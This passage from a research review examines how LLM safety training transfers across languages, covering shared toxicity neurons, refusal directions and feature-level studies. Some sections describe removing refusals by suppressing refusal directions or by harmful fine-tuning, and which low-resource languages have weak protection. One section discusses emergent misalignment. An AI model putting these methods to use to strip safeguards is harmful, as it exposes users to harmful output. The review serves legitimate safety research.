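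Turning down these 36 neurons, without any training, cut the average toxicity score over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After DPO, the same neurons were less active in every language. This explains the transfer fairly directly, since English training suppressed neurons that the model also uses to produce toxic text in other languages. The size of the fall suggests that most of the toxicity came from shared neurons, although a search that starts from English could miss neurons that matter only in Hindi. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small set of shared neurons that also affects refusal.

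### How strong is the correlation with similarity?

If the neurons are shared, training should transfer best to languages that activate them the way English does. Li and colleagues tested this with sentence retrieval, using 200 toxic prompts in each language and averaging retrieval accuracy over all of mGPT's layers. Because the prompts were toxic, this measure is somewhat closer to safety-specific similarity than retrieval on ordinary text would be.

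Toxicity fell by a larger percentage in languages with higher retrieval accuracy, with a correlation of 0.73. This is probably the most direct evidence that internal similarity predicts the transfer of safety training, so it is worth checking carefully.

There are few data points. The 17 languages appear to include English, which can't usefully be compared with itself, so the correlation probably rests on 16. To get a 95% confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ points, we can convert it to

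$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ and convert both ends back. With 16 languages, the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.90. (With 17, it starts at 0.39.) The true relationship could be anything from modest to very strong.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on three other models, and the same calculation gives these intervals:

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval with 16 languages |
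|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.90 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.13 to 0.84 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.66 | 0.24 to 0.87 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.92 |

All four correlations are positive, so a fluke in one model is an unlikely explanation. But the four results aren't independent, because they cover the same or nearly the same languages. If safety training transfers well to French and German for some reason other than similarity, it will probably do so in every model.

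The intervals are also calculated as if each language were a separate piece of evidence. Seven of them (Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, Dutch, Swedish and German) are Romance or Germanic, and Li and colleagues report that these form a cluster with the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. Such a cluster can produce a high correlation on its own. If the seven took the top seven places on both measures, but the order within the seven and within the other nine was random, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.74. Similarity would then show only which of the two groups a language belonged to, which a family tree would also show.

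Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Czech is the most informative of the four because it is Indo-European and uses the Latin script, so its poor result fits a shortage of text better than it fits linguistic distance.

Li and colleagues accept that the amount of text in a language matters. They think that less text makes a language's activations less like those for English, and that this weakens transfer. They may well be right, but similarity could also correlate with transfer if more text helped in some other way.

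### Similarity, typology and resources side by side

One study did compare the predictors directly. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, used the same English preference data and the same multilingual prompts, but with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two versions of Aya. They trained both the chat models and the pretrained models beneath them. Then they correlated the change in toxicity in each language with six possible predictors:

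| Predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| Similarity to English in family, geography and syntax (three URIEL measures) | No significant correlation in any model |
| Tokens shared with English | Low to moderate correlation, only in the two Gemma models |
| Cosine similarity of activations for translated sentences | Low to moderate correlation, only in the two Gemma models; reversed in Aya Expanse |
| Share of Common Crawl | Moderate correlation (0.4 to 0.6 in size) in all models except the Aya ones |

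Resource level predicts transfer best, and internal similarity predicts it only slightly better than linguistic distance does. The exception for Aya is weak evidence against resource level. Its developers deliberately trained it on 23 languages, so Common Crawl is probably a poor guide to its training data.

This comparison may somewhat understate how well internal similarity predicts transfer, though. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe this part of their study as a replication of Li and colleagues, but they used average cosine similarity instead of retrieval accuracy. Cosine similarity is sensitive to sentence length and to the large component that all activations share, so it could have missed a relationship that retrieval accuracy would have found. The sample is also small. With 16 or 17 languages, a rank correlation must reach roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a predictor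 with a true correlation of 0.4 would usually not have produced a significant result. Resource level may also have outperformed the other predictors partly by chance.

How far safety training reaches Dutch depends on the model. Dutch is one of English's closest relatives, and in mGPT it was in the cluster where toxicity fell most. In the newer models, Neplenbroek and colleagues found little detoxification in Dutch. Both studies used the same training data and prompts, and the linguistic distance between Dutch and English was the same, so a predictor that explains both results has to depend on the model, as internal similarity does.

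Nobody seems to have published an equivalent comparison for refusal. The closest evidence comes from *unlearning*, which trains a model to stop using particular facts or concepts. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tested how unlearning spread between languages in Aya Expanse and compared the results with three URIEL distances. Syntactic distance had the strongest correlation, at 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the unlearning method, or 12–16% of the variance. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that the effect spread more between languages with the same script or from the same family, but was also asymmetric, depending on how well pretraining had covered each language. Linguistic distance therefore seems to have some influence on how unlearning spreads, though forgetting a fact is quite different from refusing a request.

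### Refusal training in 12 European languages

The best evidence on refusal itself comes from Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a harmful answer to avoid. They then used DPO to train versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably to refuse again. Before this training, the average compliance rate was 59% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 68% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

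For the smaller model, they did a separate training run in each of the 12 languages, with 2,889 examples per run, and tested every result in all 12. This gives 132 pairs of different source and target languages. They published the compliance rates before and after, so we can calculate the share of headroom closed for every pair. These are the averages:

| Language | Branch | In the language itself | As a source, in the other 11 | As a target, from the other 11 |
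|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| French | Romance | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| German | Germanic | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Polish | Slavic | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Czech | Slavic | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Spanish | Romance | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Italian | Romance | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Slovak | Slavic | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | Romance | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
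| Slovenian | Slavic | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Lithuanian | Baltic | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Latvian | Baltic | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Refusal training transferred well overall. Even training in Latvian, the worst source language, closed an average of 63% of the headroom in the other languages. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, training in English left a lower compliance rate than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

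Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that transfer is more effective between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, but their results don't support this very well. Czech had a compliance rate of 5.6% after training in Polish, but 1.9% after French, 2.4% after English and 2.6% after German. Spanish had 2.1% after Portuguese, but 0.4% after English. As evidence, they cite the similar rates of the two languages in each pair, whatever the source language was. This shows that training affects Polish and Czech similarly, but not that training in one has an especially large effect on the other.

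Across all 132 pairs, those from the same branch average 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the rest. Part of this gap arises because most of the related pairs are Romance or Slavic, and these languages are good targets in general. To correct for this, we can give each language one score for how well it works as a source and another for how well it works as a target. These scores account for about 72% of the variance between pairs. Belonging to the same branch accounts for about 1% more, and the advantage of related pairs shrinks to 0.04.

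Lithuanian and Latvian, for example, are each other's closest living relatives, yet Latvian ranked only tenth of the 11 source languages for transfer to Lithuanian. Latvian was a weak source in general, but it did slightly better for Lithuanian than that would predict, so kinship may have helped a little.

How good a source or target a language is seems to depend on how well the model knows it. English is the best source, and the two worst sources are also the two worst targets. German's low average as a target is less reliable, because its compliance rate before training was only 26%, so even a little remaining compliance lowers the average considerably. A model that understands Latvian poorly would learn less from Latvian examples and recognise fewer harmful requests in Latvian. Data quality may also contribute, since language models wrote all the examples and probably write worse Latvian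 than French.

Ancestry could still matter more when languages are less closely related. All 12 languages are Indo-European and use the Latin script, so the experiment leaves out the languages that differ most from English. It also didn't measure internal similarity, which could well predict which languages are good sources and targets for transfer.

### The larger model transferred less evenly

The 70-billion-parameter model gives a different picture of English training. These are the shares of headroom it closed in the six languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues class as low-resource:

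| Target | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Czech | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Latvian | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Lithuanian | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Slovak | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Slovenian | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Slovenian had the second-highest share in the smaller model and the lowest in the larger one, so no fixed distance from English can predict both columns. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, but the two languages' shares were still 0.14 apart in the larger model. Each model had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

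Safety training may have transferred evenly across languages in the smaller model partly because the model learned to refuse any harmful request in English, which would work about equally well whatever the user's language. After English training, it often answered Czech, Slovak, Slovenian and German requests in the wrong language, and the share of replies in the right one dropped by nearly 40%. The larger model almost always replied in the user's language, so it had to refuse Slovenian requests in Slovenian. If this explanation is right, some of the smaller model's even transfer came from a loss of ability in those four languages.

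Krasnodębska and colleagues argue from these experiments that English training is not enough. For the larger model, the average compliance rate was 5.1% after English-only training and 0.5% after training in all 12 languages. But the multilingual run had 12 times as many examples, which may explain part of its advantage. For the smaller model, English-only training did better with a twelfth of the data, at 2.5% compared with 3.5% for multilingual training.

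Transfer is probably weaker in practice, for two reasons. First, Meta had safety-trained both models before they lost the ability to refuse, so DPO may have restored a mechanism that already worked in many languages, which is probably easier than building one from scratch. Second, the training data contained only harmful requests, always with a refusal as the preferred answer, so over-refusal, which the tests didn't measure, could have inflated the results.

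Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, got much less consistent results with small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They compared English-only safety training with training in both English and Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian, and made some worse. Adding Italian examples didn't reliably fix this, and bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. The distance between the two languages can hardly explain these results, since Italian is well-resourced, related to English and written in the same script.

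Wu and Brandao used SFT, while the other experiments got their good results with DPO. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the two methods and found that DPO reduced toxicity, but SFT on the preferred continuations from the same dataset increased it. The choice of languages may therefore matter only if the training method works.

### Why toxicity may transfer more easily than refusal

Li and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work in which refusal training had only limited effects outside English. The RefusEU experiments partly support this contrast. Krasnodębska and colleagues also gave their models two multilingual toxicity tests. Every training set-up reduced the toxicity rate from about 20% to below 5%, with only minor differences between set-ups. Compliance with harmful requests varied much more in the same models.

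A likely reason is that reducing toxicity only requires the model to stop doing something. If 36 neurons produce most of the toxic text in 17 languages, suppressing them is enough, almost regardless of how well the model interprets the prompt. Toxic prompts are also easy to detect. About 40% of those in the test contain toxic words, and a model learns the common insults in a language fairly early. A harmful request, by contrast, may contain no unusual words. To refuse it, the model has to identify what the user wants, classify it as harmful and switch to a different kind of answer, and any one of these steps can fail in a language it handles poorly.

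The tests are also easier to pass, because any continuation without toxic words counts as a success, even if it makes no sense. Li and colleagues found that the text became less natural in all six models they trained, although they found little damage to one model's general abilities in four languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues counted only continuations in the language of the prompt and still found a drop in toxicity, but some aspect of the models' writing got worse whenever the training transferred.

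Part of the contrast may come from the choice of languages. The automatic scorer covers only high- and medium-resource languages, so neither toxicity study could include Yoruba or Tajik, where refusal fails most often. Toxicity training might also fail in those languages.

### Is safety lost more evenly than it is gained?

Training can also remove safety, and this seems to spread between languages at least as easily as the effects of safety training do. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) found that harmful fine-tuning in one language weakened refusals in all nine languages tested.

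Loss plausibly depends less on distance than gain does, because a model can refuse in Thai only if every step works in Thai, from understanding the request to writing the refusal. Training only has to break one of those steps to stop the model refusing, and if Thai shares that step with English, damage in English will carry over. The model already has the knowledge of Thai it needs to give a harmful answer.

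Harmless training can weaken refusals as well, and Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used it to compare languages. They took 1,000 ordinary instructions with answers, translated them into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. If the damage faded with distance, training in English should have harmed English refusals the most. These are the compliance rates in English (%) for the smallest model of each family:

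| Model | Before | After English training | After Portuguese training | After Hindi training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

In Gemma and Llama, training in Hindi damaged English refusals more than training in English did. Hawkins and colleagues chose Hindi and Portuguese because they had the largest effects on Gemma, which exaggerates the pattern in the Gemma row but not in the Llama row. The fall for Qwen is probably not an improvement in safety, since the model also became less willing to answer harmless requests.

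The larger models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, changed less and in less predictable ways. Gemma-3-4B generally refused more in English after training in another language. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

In the smallest Llama and Gemma models, training in a better-resourced language led to a larger relative rise in compliance in that same language, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70. Resource level correlated more weakly with the effect on English refusals in those two models, and not significantly in any of the six. With only nine languages, this test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

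Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved each model's internal refusal direction, which they calculated from English requests. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest rises in compliance, but in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small movements went with more refusals. Safety predictions based on the Llama pattern would therefore be backwards for the other two models.

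The loss can still differ between languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers trained Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on English examples and tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The bad behaviour appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. It seemed to be associated with a single direction in the model's activations, and it was strongest in the languages whose activations overlapped most with that direction.

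This suggests that internal similarity also matters when models lose safety, and that measuring similarity along the direction that the training changes may be more useful than measuring it over ordinary sentences. But a misalignment direction can only be found after a model has become misaligned, so this overlap can help explain where the damage spread but can't be used to predict it.

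## Do languages share the same internal refusal signal?

Training experiments show how much safety training transfers between languages, but not which part of the model is responsible. The main candidate is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. If English and Thai have the same refusal direction, training that changes how a model responds to it in English should also change refusals in Thai.

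Refusal directions are nearly parallel among languages that models already protect well, even across different language families and scripts. They diverge in some low-resource languages, and the same language's direction can be close to the English one in one model and unrelated to it in another.

### How researchers compute and compare refusal directions

Researchers compute a language's refusal direction at a single layer, usually from the activations at a token near the end of each prompt:

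$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, including the language itself. To compare two languages, researchers calculate the cosine between their directions. Here is an invented example with only two numbers per activation:

| Language | Harmful average | Harmless average | Difference | Cosine with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
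| English | (9, 5) | (1, 1) | (8, 4) | 1 |
| A | (4, 7) | (2, 6) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| B | (3, 9) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | 0 |

In language A, harmful requests shift the activations in the same direction as in English but only a quarter as far. The cosine between the two shifts is still 1, because cosine ignores length. In language B, the shift is at right angles to the English one, so the cosine is 0. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so a high cosine is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

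A high cosine doesn't prove that the directions have anything to do with refusal, though, because the harmful and harmless requests may differ in length or topic too. Researchers therefore test whether changing the direction changes the model's behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports such tests on chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests in English. The models mostly stopped refusing when the direction was suppressed, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless instructions.

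Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sets of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, in which every direction affects refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but strengthening any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The refusal directions of two languages could therefore have a low cosine similarity and still have the same effect on refusal.

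The difference of averages may also mix two signals, one for the harmfulness of a request and one for the decision to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes earlier evidence that models represent the two separately.

### Parallel directions across families and scripts

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of 14 languages, which come from seven families and use seven writing systems. For each language, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests translated from the same English collection. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the directions were approximately parallel across languages. They were closest to parallel around layer 12 in Llama and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma.

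The directions also had similar effects. Suppressing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every well-protected language. Suppressing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had almost the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in all those languages. Strengthening a direction also affected other languages. With the English direction strengthened, Gemma complied with no harmful requests in most languages.

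The German refusal direction removed nearly all refusals in both Dutch and Thai, even though German is much closer to Dutch in ancestry, grammar and script. If languages shared a refusal signal only to the extent that they resembled each other, the German direction should have worked poorly in Thai. The result is strong evidence against typological distance as a predictor, at least among these languages.

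But the effect was almost complete in every language, which leaves little variation for general internal similarity to predict. The models had also already been through safety training, which may itself have made the directions parallel.

The choice of requests may also have increased the cosines. The harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the two sets differ in topic and style in the same way in all 14 languages. The effects on refusal show that the directions capture more than these differences, but the differences could still explain part of the similarity.

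Yoruba was the exception. Suppressing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, eliminating about 70% of refusals. Strengthening it lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%. The Yoruba direction had little effect in most other languages. It had somewhat more effect in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to languages where the model already refuses reliably.

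One possible reason is that they built the directions after discarding harmful requests the model was inclined to answer, so that the average would reflect refusal. In a language where a model rarely refuses, this leaves fewer requests, and those may be unusual. A Yoruba direction could therefore perform poorly partly because it is a poor estimate.

### Why parallel directions don't guarantee protection

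Llama complied with harmful requests far more often in Korean than in German, although the two languages' refusal directions were nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poor separation between the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. As with language A in the example, harmful requests in Korean may shift the activations in the right direction but not far enough.

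They measured separation with the *silhouette score*. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance from the other requests in its own group and $b$ its average distance from those in the other group. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the final score is the average over all requests. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. Five of the languages had these scores:

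| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 |

English has the cleanest separation in every model, as the explanation predicts. In Gemma, the five languages rank in the same order on separation as on protection. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest separation and by far the highest compliance rate. In Llama, German has the lowest separation of the five but is almost as well protected as English.

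Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. This is plausible because compactness raises the silhouette score, but that also makes the score an unreliable guide to protection.

Individual requests provide better evidence for their explanation. When a model answered a harmful request, the request's activations generally fell between those of requests it refused and those of harmless requests. When the researchers shifted these activations towards those of the refused requests, the models refused at least 75% of the previously answered requests in all six languages tested. Some of these rates come from very few requests. For example, Gemma had answered only about eight in German. Still, the results suggest that many failures happen because a request's activations don't move far enough towards refusal,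 even though the model has a working refusal signal in that language.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages with very little text, so its results might have been peculiar to Yoruba. Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model already complies with most harmful requests in the last two, so Ivanova measured each direction's effect as a share of headroom, which here means the share of the remaining refusals that disappeared with the direction suppressed:

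| Source of the direction | Tested in English | Tested in Belarusian | Tested in Bashkir | Tested in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The Belarusian refusal direction works much like the English one. It removed 93% of English refusals, and the English direction removed nearly all the Belarusian ones. The Bashkir and Tajik directions removed far fewer refusals, even in their own languages. A negative value means the model refused more often than before.

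Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That is too strong for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English. The weak results in the last two columns are also less certain than those in the first two, because Qwen initially refused only about 12% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik. With so few refusals, a change in a few dozen replies greatly changes the share of refusals removed.

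Both directions worked better in Belarusian than in English. All three languages use Cyrillic and have had long contact with Russian, so the model may process them in some shared way that it doesn't use for English. Alternatively, the model's refusals may be easier to disrupt in Belarusian, where they were less reliable from the start.

The table also shows a difference that distance alone cannot explain. The English direction removed 81% of Bashkir refusals, while the Bashkir direction removed 1% of English ones. Typological distance, genealogical distance and cosine similarity are all symmetric, so each has the same value whichever language is the source. An explanation also needs some further fact about the source language, such as how reliably the model refuses in it.

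Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova interprets the last two results as a sign of the English direction's limits, but strengthening it still eliminated more than half of the compliance in those two languages, where the model had almost no protection.

Harmful-harmless separation followed protection more closely here than in the earlier study. The silhouette scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. The languages' compliance rates follow the same order, except that Tajik and Bashkir, which are close together, are reversed. Both measures follow the languages' resource classes rather than their ancestry. Yoruba's score was 0.288 in the smaller Qwen model, so separation depends on the model and the layer as well as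 the language.

### The signal can be at a different layer

Ivanova compared the directions at layer 30, where the English one had been most effective. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while the Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik directions differed from it substantially. The cosine similarity between Bashkir and English was about −0.01, which is what we would expect from two unrelated directions.

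The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. The model therefore seems to form a signal related to the English one in both languages, but at different depths, so a comparison at layer 30 would miss much of it.

A low cosine at one layer is weak evidence that two languages have no common refusal signal. Even a high cosine at some layer doesn't guarantee an effect on refusal. If the Bashkir signal matches the English one only at layer 38, it may come too late to trigger the steps that produce a refusal in English, though Ivanova didn't test this explanation. Searching every layer for the best match can also inflate the cosine, and Ivanova gives confidence intervals for the compliance rates and separation scores but not for the cosines.

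Geometric similarity also failed to predict behaviour at layer 30, where the Tajik direction was nearly at right angles to the English one but still removed 30% of English refusals. This fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that geometrically different directions can have similar effects.

Ivanova's results come from one model and three new languages. They are good evidence that Yoruba is not the only exception, but they can't show which property of a language makes its direction weak. Bashkir and Tajik are both low-resource, poorly protected and harder to translate into, and any of these could be the cause.

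### The same language in different models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three models. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each that sounded natural in the local culture. At layer 16, the researchers measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

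$$R = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}}$$

Unlike the cosine, this measure takes length into account. Language A in the first example has a cosine of 1 with English but retains only 20/80, or 25%, of the English direction. A negative value means that harmful requests move the activations slightly away from the English refusal direction. For the corrected translations, the results (%) were:

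| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%, or 27.7% with the culturally adapted questions. The cosine similarity between Swahili and English is 0.46 in Llama, −0.02 in Qwen and −0.15 in Mistral.

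Linguistic distance is the same for every model, so it can't explain these differences in Swahili. The explanation must involve the models themselves, perhaps how much Swahili was in their training data or which languages were used in their safety training. Llama's refusals are partly consistent with its geometry. Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili, compared with 22.9% for Qwen.

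The low values in the rest of the table are harder to interpret because the harmless prompts came from a different dataset for each source of text. For example, the harmless prompts in Twi were translated sentences, while those in Hausa and Swahili were instructions. The difference between harmful and harmless averages therefore includes differences between datasets, which vary by language.

These dataset differences could hide a shared signal. Suppose harmful requests produce the same shift in English and Twi, but the dataset differences are three times as large as that shift and point in unrelated directions in the two languages. The cosine between the English and Twi directions would then be $1/(1+3^2)$, or 0.1, and Twi would retain only 10% of the English direction.

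The same problem affects the comparison between translated and culturally adapted questions. Oppong and colleagues found cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 between the directions for the two versions within each language. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both, so the directions share any dataset difference and would look similar even if the questions had little in common.

When Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless requests in every language, they found that a direction from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. All three models received the same Swahili text, so the difference between Llama and the other two in Swahili is more convincing than the low values themselves.

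Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin a standard refusal. Averaged over the models, the probability was 3.6% in Hausa and 0.2% in Swahili, although Swahili retained more of the English direction on average. This is a rough check, because the estimate covers only a fixed list of refusal phrases and the models often replied in the wrong language or produced nonsense. It doesn't show that retaining more of the English direction leads to more refusals.

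The study has other limitations. It compared all the languages at one layer, so it could have missed signals at other layers, as in Bashkir. The models also split Amharic into many small tokens, which may distort the activations before any refusal signal forms. And Oppong and colleagues didn't test whether changing the directions affected refusals.

### English shares the fewest safety features

A refusal direction combines everything that distinguishes harmful requests into one vector. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied smaller components using *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few *features* chosen from thousands of fixed directions. One feature might be active in text about chemistry and another in Hindi text.

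The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with English, German, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, Vietnamese and Indonesian. For each language, it selected the five features at each layer that best predicted harmful replies and the five that best predicted harmless replies, which included refusals. To compare two languages, it matched each feature in one with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the cosine similarities.

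The amount of sharing depended on the model. In Qwen's late layers, Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese had many features in common. Feature similarity reached 0.68 for harmful replies, between Arabic and Russian, and 0.75 for harmless replies, between Indonesian and Vietnamese. These five languages belong to five different families, and the group did not include German, which is more closely related to Russian than the other four are. In Llama's late layers, feature similarity for harmful replies did not exceed 0.17 between any two languages.

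Of the eight languages, English was the least similar to the others in all three models. In the late layers, its highest similarity to any other language was 0.09 in Llama, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen. Yet English is the usual source language for safety training, and it was the best source in the refusal experiments by Krasnodębska and colleagues. If similarity to the source were all that mattered, English should have been one of the worst sources.

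English can be this isolated here even though its refusal direction is nearly parallel to those of other languages, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared harmful replies with harmless ones. Different features in different languages can also add up to the same overall direction.

The isolation could also be partly an artefact of the method. The autoencoders for Llama and Qwen had about 33,000 and 115,000 features per layer, so the top five are a tiny fraction of them, and a small change in the ranking could replace a shared feature with a language-specific one. Because the autoencoders were trained mainly on English text, they may also have divided English activations into finer features than activations from other languages, which would make English look more distinctive than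 it is.

Results again varied by layer. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but safety features in the late layers best predicted harmful and harmless replies. A similarity score from the middle layers could therefore be high even if the languages diverge in the late layers.

### Features tied to the language of the reply

In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the features linked to harmful replies overlapped with features that identify the language. In Gemma, the two sets were mostly separate. Suppressing the Hindi features linked to harmful replies made all three models safer in Hindi. The share of harmful replies fell from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama, from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen and from 10.9% to 7.5% in Gemma. But Llama and Qwen also replied in Hindi much less often, while Gemma's reply language hardly changed.

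Another experiment gives a small direct test of whether similarity helps safety carry over. Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones while the models answered Vietnamese requests:

| Model | Similarity of the features | Harmful replies before (%) | Harmful replies after (%) | Share removed | Fall in text written in Vietnamese (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.03 | 26.5 | 20.1 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
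| Gemma | 0.22 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Qwen | 0.81 | 19.6 | 15.6 | 0.20 | 61.3 |

The share of harmful replies removed was about the same in all three models, even though internal language similarity ranged from almost none to very high. Similarity did predict the side effect. Qwen mostly stopped writing in Vietnamese, while Llama continued to do so almost as before.

This result covers only three models and one layer, which wasn't where the safety signals were strongest, so it can't rule out a benefit from similarity. The researchers also didn't report results for randomly chosen features, so part of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model in general. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that closer features always mean better transfer.

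### What would have to be similar?

The simplest similarity account predicts that the closer a language is to English inside a model, the better English safety training will work in that language. Unlike linguistic distance, this can explain why safety training transfers to the same language better in some models than in others. But a single similarity score for each pair of languages isn't enough.

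Whether the model refuses a harmful request in Korean depends on whether Korean and English share a refusal direction and on how far the request moves the activations along it. The cosine similarity measures only how closely the two languages' directions match. The layer also matters, because a signal that forms too late may have no effect. The source language matters too, since a direction taken from a language in which the model rarely refuses works poorly in almost every language.

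It is therefore more plausible that transfer depends on the similarity of the directions, the size of the shift, and the strength of refusal in the source language. Nobody has yet shown that these three measurements, combined and taken before safety training, predict how much the training transfers.

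## Do models fail to recognise harm in some languages, or fail to refuse it?

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. A safety test records the same failure in both cases, but the difference matters for predicting transfer. If the model fails to recognise harm, internal similarity should predict transfer fairly well, because the unsafe languages would be those where the model's representation of harm doesn't resemble the English one. If it recognises harm but doesn't act on it, English safety training can fail in one of two languages even when their internal representations are similar.

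Both failures seem to occur. In languages such as Swahili, models often recognise a harmful request but don't refuse it, while in the languages with the least text, such as Guaraní, they don't reliably recognise the harm.
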